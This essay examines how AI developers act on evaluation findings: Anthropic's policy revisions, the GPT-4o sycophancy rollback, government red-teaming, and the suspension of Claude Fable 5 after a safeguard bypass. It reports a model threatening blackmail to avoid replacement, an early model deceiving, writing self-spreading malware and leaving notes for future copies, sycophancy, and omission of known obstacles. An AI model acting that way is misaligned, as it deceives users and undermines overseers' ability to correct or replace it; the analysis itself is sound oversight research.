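In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the model's dishonesty and failure to ask permission. That decision fits the new rule, but it came 17 months and several public incidents after the sycophancy case, which may have had little to do with it.

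### A promise dropped before it applied

A developer can also avoid a conflict between an evaluation result and its own rules by changing the rules. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) by the time it reached ASL-3. Defining the next level of danger in advance makes it harder for a company to adjust the definition to suit a model it already wants to sell.

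When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete reported that the company had not kept a promise in its 2023 policy to define capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was correct, but the policy still lacked the warning sign evaluations, so outsiders had no agreed test for checking Anthropic's statement that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

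The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the decision to 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release. Anthropic explained there that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, so defining the next level's evaluations in advance would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The point about levels is fair, since a model could be close to a dangerous ability in biology and far from one in AI research, but Anthropic could have written warning-sign tests for each threshold separately.

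The dispute was also about openness. Obsolete found the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main version history. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists the new commitment under March 2025 but not the one it replaced. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, saying the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. That requirement makes a careless change less likely, but the company still controls the process.

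Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release. Its ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to protect against, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's later rewrite, recalls in his personal account *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some colleagues had thought the company was trying to stop such insiders. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time they had. The change may well have been sensible, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the first model had to meet it.

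### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the commitment to temporarily stop training more powerful models if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment.

Anthropic's old promise to pause had exceptions, though many people had understood it as unconditional. Williams and Freund trace these exceptions through the earlier versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Under the second version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent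 protections. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors and apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

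| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or has lost its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until it matches them |
| A competitor is close and has weaker safety measures | No promise to delay |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi points out that Anthropic's list omits the last situation, which he considers the most likely.

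Anthropic's main reason is that one company's pause might not make the world safer. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The cost-benefit rule for safeguards makes this argument easier to follow: a pause is worthwhile only if the probability of danger $p$ exceeds its cost divided by the loss it prevents. If it costs $5 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion, that requires

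$$p>\frac{5}{10}=0.5$$

If competitors continue, so that the pause prevents only a tenth of the loss, the required probability becomes

$$p>\frac{5}{1}=5$$

No probability is that high, so on these invented numbers the company should never pause alone. But the calculation leaves out the chance that a pause would persuade governments or competitors to act. It also relies on estimates from a company with billions in revenue at stake. A promise made in advance is useful because it limits how much such estimates can influence the decision.

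Anthropic (2026) also blamed the state of testing when it announced the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it convince governments and other companies to act, but inconclusive results were weak evidence for action. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security standards.

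Karnofsky gives another reason, which concerns the evaluations themselves. Under the old policy, the company would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. He led the rewrite of the policy, so he has an interest in criticising the old version, but his account is more credible because it is embarrassing for an employee to admit. If he is right, making release depend strictly on evaluation results can distort the evaluations.

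Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out confidently was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A model above the threshold would have needed a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risk from misaligned goals. Anthropic published a similar document anyway, a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 of the policy removed this threshold and kept only a much higher one.

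Zvi mainly objects that the new policy contains no gate that a model must pass before release. Anthropic promises a "strong argument" in some cases but judges that argument itself, and he thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will weaken their own policies in response. They still came to view the rewrite more favourably, because existing protections stayed in place and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Chris Painter of METR, who told *TIME* that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

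The rewrite came during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, and some coverage connected the two. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models. The deadline may have affected the timing of the rewrite, but it probably didn't cause it. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the dispute was about how the military could use the models, not when Anthropic should pause.

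Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic can therefore still pause after dropping the promise, but it decides for itself when a voluntary pause starts and ends. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. This suggests that investors did not regard the delay as a serious loss, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

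Karnofsky had argued that public goals could motivate Anthropic even without a threat to stop training. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers some support for this. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounties (programmes that pay people for finding such weaknesses). Anthropic reported that it had reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. However, it set the goal and judged the result itself, and missing the target would not have required it to hold back a model.

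### Four kinds of going ahead

The common criticism that a developer ignored a warning can describe four situations: no rule required the developer to act, stronger evidence contradicted the warning, the developer openly accepted the risk and added safeguards, or the developer overruled the warning without giving a reason. More than one can apply to the same release.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' concerns because no launch rule covered sycophancy and because it believed the A/B test was stronger evidence than the testers' impressions. Better rules would have helped with the first problem, but fixing the second would also have required someone to notice that the A/B test rewarded the same behaviour as the training.

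Anthropic openly accepted some risk when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Before release, it found that the model was more susceptible to misuse when operating a computer through its graphical interface. In some tests, the model gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. NDTV's summary that the model "assisted in developing chemical weapons" is stronger than the passage it quotes. Anthropic released the model with its ASL-3 protections and later published its reasoning in its *Risk Report* (2026). It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it counted included Anthropic remaining in a position to do useful things, so the judgement was not neutral. Because the company published the finding, the safeguards and the reasoning, readers can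 identify where they disagree.

| Case | Warning | Why it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers felt that something was off | No rule on sycophancy; A/B test looked like stronger evidence |
| Claude Opus 4 | None from the missing ASL-4 warning-sign tests | No rule required them, because Anthropic had dropped its promise |
| Claude Opus 4.6, misuse | Some help with chemical weapons in tests | Risk openly accepted, with safeguards |
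| Claude Opus 4.6, research ability | Threshold hard to rule out | Anthropic judged the evidence to point the other way, partly subjectively |
| GPT-6.2 | Left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra | Possibly overruled without a stated reason |

Anthropic was following its policy when it released Claude Opus 4, but only because it had changed that policy in March. Checking compliance against the current version alone would miss that change.

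Of these cases, GPT-6.2 comes closest to a developer overruling a warning without giving a reason, though that classification is uncertain. OpenAI disclosed the weakness, but outsiders can't tell why the company considered it acceptable. Clearer examples are hard to find because a developer that wants to avoid questions about overruling a warning can keep the warning unpublished. The GPT-4o case would have stayed hidden if users had not complained. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it disclosed its testers' concerns only after the rollback.

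## How do outsiders' findings reach a developer's decisions?

Outsiders who find a fault in a model can't retrain it themselves, so they have to persuade the developer or someone who can put pressure on the developer, such as a customer, an investor or a government. When users complained about the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI still had to decide whether to withdraw it.

### Telling the developer privately

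The most direct route is a private message to the developer. Its staff have to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and get someone to fix it, so they need to know which version of the model the finder tested, the prompts used and the outputs. A private report works well for faults that others could exploit, because the developer can fix them before attackers hear about them.

This route is weak because the developer alone decides whether the finding matters. If it considers the fault minor, the finder can only publish or go to someone else. A message can also reach the wrong person. If the researchers at the invented children's hospital had written to customer support about the 70 failures, an employee might have thanked them and closed the ticket without the head of post-training ever hearing of it.

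### Testers the developer invites

A developer that invites outsiders to test a model normally has staff waiting for the results. The testers need access to a version close to the one that will ship, and enough time for their findings to affect it.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described fixes that followed tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI. OpenAI's post was *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). According to BrainAI Pro's summary of it, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and built a demonstration attack that got past the agent's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day.

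A success rate of one half is worse than it may sound, because attackers can try again. If each attempt works with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=0.5$, three attempts are enough to succeed 87.5% of the time.

AISI had been testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse weekly since May, using tools that the public doesn't have. This schedule lets testers try to break a fix soon after the developer makes it, without relying on someone to decide months later to repeat the work. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI and AISI's work with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) adds that the vulnerabilities were found both before deployment and in later testing.

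The ChatGPT Agent repair is a fairly convincing case of a result causing a change. CAISI found specific flaws and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, which leaves little room for another explanation. But fixing a security flaw seldom reduces a developer's sales or delays a launch, so these fixes are weak evidence of how a company responds when acting on a finding would do either. The companies and the agencies also had an interest in announcing successes.

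Apollo Research gave Anthropic more demanding advice in May 2025, recommending against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic had hired Apollo to examine the model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that this version schemed and deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo had seen it try to write self-spreading malicious programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but objected to how often it deceived people when deception was useful.

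Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, though not the version Apollo had tested. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes the company's reply that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen. Anthropic attributed the findings mostly, but not entirely, to the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, a fault it had not yet fixed. Quartz also notes that Apollo's version predated the protections in the final model.

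Anthropic therefore followed the advice only in part. If its own tests had already led it to plan the repair, Apollo's report may have changed only the public record. That record still has value, because a company is less likely to play down a problem that an outside group has described in print. A critic whose comment appears with Obsolete's article found it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final model. A second test would have been particularly useful because Anthropic had conceded that system prompts did not explain all of the deception. Apollo had also advised against using the early version internally, but outsiders cannot observe whether staff kept doing so.

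### Customers, the press and investors

Customers can put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy. They need to know how a system performs on their own work, which general benchmarks rarely measure. They could test it themselves, but the contract may forbid that. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a startup that offered a law school an early licence for its AI platform. The terms barred the school from any "test or review" of the system, even though the school's faculty included experts in AI governance. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, but a buyer with fewer lawyers might have accepted it.

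US federal agencies are better placed than the law school, because procurement rules require them to keep the ability to test AI tools they use with the public or for high-stakes decisions. But Ho and colleagues name funding and independence as the main obstacles to good evaluation, and an agency can't use its right to test if it has nobody to run the tests.

Even a customer who finds a serious fault may not get it fixed. If a clinic cancels the hypothetical assistant because it guesses drug doses, the company sees a lost subscription, which could equally mean that the price was too high. The clinic has to tell its reason to someone who can pass it on to the engineers.

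It is hard to establish how much benchmark results influence customers or investment. Dave and colleagues built both effects into their simulation as assumptions, so it cannot measure them, and they call the influence on investment only plausible. Sales figures alone wouldn't settle the question either, because customers might have chosen a high-scoring model without the score. Such a model is often better in other ways, and its launch usually comes with advertising.

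Journalists can bring a finding to customers, investors and officials at once. They need evidence they can check and a story readers will follow, which favours dramatic findings over important ones. When Anthropic published its tests of Opus 4, Axios put blackmail in the headline. In a fictional scenario, the model had threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Quartz reported Anthropic's explanation that the scenario left the model only blackmail or accepting its replacement. Apollo's advice appeared further down in the Axios article, although it was more relevant to whether the company should release the model. Press coverage probably works best when the fault is easy to see and tied to a named company, as in Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis systems.

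Investors can withhold money or use whatever formal rights they have over the company. They need to know how a fault will affect the company's revenue, legal liability or reputation. But they also profit from releases, so they may prefer a quiet repair to a delay. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's newest model. Despite Amazon's financial interest, the finding reached the US government within days.

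### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards.

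What followed is one of the few cases with public evidence for all six links between a result and a change.

| Link | What happened |
|---|---|
| Someone produces a result | Amazon's researchers bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards |
| It reaches someone who can decide | Amazon tells Anthropic, and on 11 June its chief executive tells the Treasury secretary |
| That person believes it and finds it relevant | Officials see a national security threat, while Anthropic sees a minor flaw |
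| A decision changes | On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricts foreign access and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| The system changes | Anthropic trains a new classifier |
| A re-test shows the effect | The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tests the safeguards |

Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

The finding may have reached the government largely by chance. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, already had a call scheduled with White House officials on another subject. He mentioned the bypass, and the officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models.

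Other reports make the contact look more deliberate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials to share a written report, and that at least five other companies also called. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a *Politico* source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If that is right, officials were looking for problems and might have found this one without Amazon's call.

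The two sides also disagree about the next day. An official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, without any details of the threat. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, who wrote that Amodei had "refused" to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused a fix.

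At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Amazon's report almost certainly triggered the order, since the order came only a day later. It is much less clear whether the same report about another company's model would have had the same effect. Anthropic and the administration had been in conflict for months over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The *Post* also reported that officials had lost trust in Anthropic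 after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

### What the government did not disclose

The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain which military uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that the government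 had presented its evidence of a bypass only verbally.

Officials may have had evidence they could not publish. Financial Express relays a *Semafor* report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same bypass. The report did not establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about the order. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. When asked whether his bureau had done an analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation by Kessler's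 bureau when he withdrew the controls. These statements don't establish who had assessed the bypass before the order, or whether anyone in government had tried to reproduce it.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main objection was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic asked to write the demonstration code did so, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

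The objection rests on a comparison. Let $c_F$ be the most difficult attack someone can carry out with the bypassed model, and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ the most difficult ones they can carry out with each of the other available models. The bypass adds danger only to the extent that

$$c_F>\max(c_1,\dots,c_n)$$

Anthropic's tests show that other models are equally good at the tasks in Amazon's report. But those tasks were apparently easy, and models of different ability can all do easy tasks, so $c_F$ could still be higher than the rest.

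Settling the matter would require testing the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 then succeeded, the government's alarm would be justified. Administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe testing it on such tasks.

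Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report and that the model had done what defenders need from it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, also supported Anthropic's position in an open letter. Their support is worth taking seriously because of their expertise, but they also wanted to use the model, and most had probably not seen the report.

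The dispute was partly about what counts as serious. Anthropic points out that developers and governments have no agreed way to rate a bypass, and it is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
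- how easily other people could find or obtain it

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 mostly concerns the first two criteria. A bypass could score low on those and high on the others, so the weighting will matter. A common scale would make private reports to developers work better, because finders could argue about a score instead of relying on the developer's impression. However, the companies writing the scale will have their own models rated on it.

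### The repair and its cost

Anthropic considered the bypass minor but fixed it anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier that targets exactly the behaviour in Amazon's report. The report therefore clearly determined what Anthropic changed, but government pressure is probably why the repair was so urgent. Anthropic also had a financial reason to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will.

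It is unclear whether Anthropic would have fixed the bypass without the order. Amazon had notified it privately, and OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent without an order. But Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it thought the bypass only let through requests within that margin, so it might reasonably have left the repair for later.

Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to one technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and monitoring may catch a user who keeps trying. Anthropic adds that even when the classifier misses, the answer may lack the detail an attacker needs. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.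 If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the suspension is harder to understand.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about excessive restrictions even before the change. Anthropic did not say how many more requests it now blocks, but a rough calculation shows why even a small increase matters. The number of additional harmless requests blocked for each additional attack blocked is

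$$\frac{N_h\,\Delta f}{N_a\,\Delta s}$$

Here $N_h$ and $N_a$ are the numbers of harmless requests and attacks, and $\Delta f$ and $\Delta s$ are the increases in the share of each that the classifier blocks. Suppose users make 10 million harmless coding requests a day and 1,000 attempts at the bypass. If the classifier blocks another 0.5% of the harmless requests and another 99% of the attempts, it blocks about 50 more harmless requests for every additional attempt it stops.

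Those interruptions also affect people who protect software, as CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* points out. Blocking requests may also have little benefit. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If Anthropic is right about weaker models, a blocked user might get much the same answer from the replacement.

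### What regulators can compel

The US government stopped Fable 5 with a power that Congress had not designed for AI services. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. Kessler told Congress that the letter also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The department combined this power with its authority over emerging technologies under a 2018 law, which an export control expert told Reuters it had never used before.

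The legal basis for the controls is doubtful. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights. According to Harvard Law Review, the department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that access is similar to a transfer because users can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

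Officials can also get much of what they want without ordering it. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. After the Fable 5 case, Kessler told Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request. The government didn't need to impose a licence requirement, although the one it imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier may have made the request more persuasive.

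Anthropic, in turn, agreed to work with officials on protocols for future models, report malicious activity, and give government testers early access and computing power for their research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. These terms give officials earlier and better test results, but neither the executive order nor the agreement sets a score at which they must act. Christopher Padilla, a former export control official, wrote on LinkedIn that this kind of case-by-case policy was unpredictable for companies, CyberScoop reports.

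The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Outside findings can formally reach the Commission through a panel of independent scientists, which can alert it to a risk.

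These powers began a month after Fable 5 returned, so they played no part in that case. A finding like Amazon's could now lead the Commission to run its own tests of the model before asking for a withdrawal, and the developer would know which law applied. But the early steps can remain confidential, so the Commission may have used its powers even if there has been no fine or recall.

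## What would show that a published result caused a change?

The public record of the Claude Fable 5 case shows in unusual detail how one finding led to a repair. Outsiders normally know only that someone published a result and that the product later improved. This is weak evidence that the result caused the improvement, because developers update their products all the time. If a company releases a better model every four months, almost any published result will be followed by an improvement within half a year, even if nobody at the company has read it.

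### Other reasons a product improves

In the invented hospital test, the assistant's failures fell from 70 to 12 out of 200 questions after the paper came out. Several things other than the paper could explain that drop.

The most obvious alternative explanation is general progress, which can be very fast. NIST announced that face recognition software had improved twentyfold between 2014 and 2018, to a failure rate of 0.2%. Researchers who criticised a typical product in 2014 and tested it again in 2018 would probably have found a large improvement, whether or not its makers had responded to the criticism.

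The company may also have planned the fix before the result was published. If its engineers began writing training examples about missing facts in January and the hospital published its paper in March, the paper did not prompt the fix in a June release. To spot this, outsiders need to know when the work started, but companies usually announce it only when it is finished.

A scandal can prompt both a published result and a change to the model. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose to a parent. The story prompts hospital researchers to write a test and the company to retrain its chatbot. The researchers' paper and the retrained chatbot then appear within months of each other, although the company would have retrained it without the paper.

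Researchers who single out a product because of a terrible score should also expect a somewhat better score next time, even if the product stays the same. The terrible score was probably partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose products' true error rates have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, and chance adds a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to each test. If both follow a normal distribution, an unchanged product that scored $y_1$ on the first test can expect the following score on a second test with new questions:

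$$\mathbb{E}[y_2\mid y_1]=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(y_1-\mu)$$

If the average error rate is 20%, $\tau$ is 6 points and $\sigma$ is 3 points (about right for 200 questions), a product with a 35% error rate on the first test will average 32% on the second. With only 50 questions, $\sigma$ is about 6 points and the expected second error rate is 27.5%. The hospital's drop from 35% to 6% is far too large for this explanation, but a five-point drop on a small test could easily be luck.

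The test may also have changed between the two dates. The researchers might have dropped some ambiguous questions, scored more leniently, or reached the assistant through a different app that gives it different standing instructions. Or the company might have trained the assistant on the published questions, which would improve the score far more than the behaviour. Unlike the other explanations, this one means the paper did cause a change, though not the improvement that parents care about.

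### Weighing evidence by how expected it is

Political scientists use process tracing to work out why something happened in a single case. They list the competing explanations, then look for evidence that would be much more likely under one than under the others. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which the suspects are the hypotheses and the clues are the evidence.

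Collier describes four tests, which build on Stephen Van Evera's work from 1997. They differ in whether failing a test rules out an explanation and whether passing confirms it. The examples in the table apply the tests to the claim that the hospital's paper led the company to retrain its assistant.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example from the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
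| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The company ships an update within six months |
| Hoop | Still possible | Eliminated | Somebody at the company knew of the result before it chose the new training |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible | An internal memo orders the training and gives the paper as the reason |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated | Complete minutes show that managers rejected the training, read the paper, then approved the training because of it |

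Most of what outsiders learn about AI companies is what Collier calls "straw in the wind" evidence, which supports an explanation without proving it. Collier's example comes from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dog did nothing on the night a racehorse disappeared. This suggests that the dog knew the visitor, which points to the horse's trainer, but it doesn't prove that he took the horse. BetterEvaluation, a website with guidance for evaluators, cautions that in practice there is rarely "doubly decisive" evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others.

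The four tests are a rough guide, and in a 2019 addendum Collier recommends combining them with Bayesian tools that treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. Let $H$ be the claim that the result mattered and $E$ a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim once the evidence is in:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

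Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% probability that the paper mattered to the company. She then learns that the company updated the assistant within six months. She thinks such an update was 90% likely if the paper mattered, but also 70% likely if it didn't, because the company updates its products so often. The probability rises only to

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3+0.7\times 0.7}=\frac{0.27}{0.76}\approx 36\%$$

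Now suppose that instead of the update she learns of an internal memo that cites the paper as the reason for the new training. She thinks there was a 50% chance of such a memo if the paper mattered, since many decisions leave no written trace, and a 2% chance if it didn't. The probability becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.3}{0.5\times 0.3+0.02\times 0.7}=\frac{0.15}{0.164}\approx 91\%$$

The update is much weaker evidence than the memo that the paper mattered, even though the update was the more likely of the two if it did. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely it is if the paper mattered than if it didn't, which is about 1.3 for the update and 25 for the memo. If she had both, and neither made the other more or less likely under either explanation, the probability that the paper mattered would be about 93%, so the update adds almost nothing to the memo.

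The same rule applies to missing evidence. If six months pass without an update, the probability falls from 30% to 12.5%. If she searches all the company's records and finds no memo, it falls to about 18%. But most outsiders can't search those records. If an existing memo had only a one in fifty chance of leaking, not having seen one lowers the probability only to 29.8%. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence that it ignored a result.

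These likelihoods are all judgements, and some are easier to defend than others. The outsider can estimate the 70% by checking how often the company improved behaviours that no outside paper had criticised. The 2% for the memo is harder to defend, because somebody who already wanted the new training might have cited a convenient paper to win an argument about staffing. If the chance of that is 20% rather than 2%, the memo raises the probability only to 52%. A public announcement thanking the researchers has the same weakness, because the company benefits from looking responsive whether or not the paper influenced it.

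The example also treats "the result mattered" and "something else caused the change" as opposites, although both may be true. In his addendum, Collier cites work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that can be true together. The company might have planned the new training for the autumn and brought it forward to June after reading the paper. Or it might have planned to fix questions about weight, and added allergies because the paper mentioned them. It helps to specify whether the result changed if a repair happened, when it happened or how much it covered, because each claim needs different evidence.

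### Comparing companies that a study named with others

Process tracing examines a single case. Another approach is to compare companies that a study criticised by name with similar ones that it left out. If general progress explains the named companies' improvement, both groups should improve about equally.

The standard method is called difference-in-differences. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the named companies' average error rates before and after publication, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ those of the unnamed companies. The estimated effect of naming is

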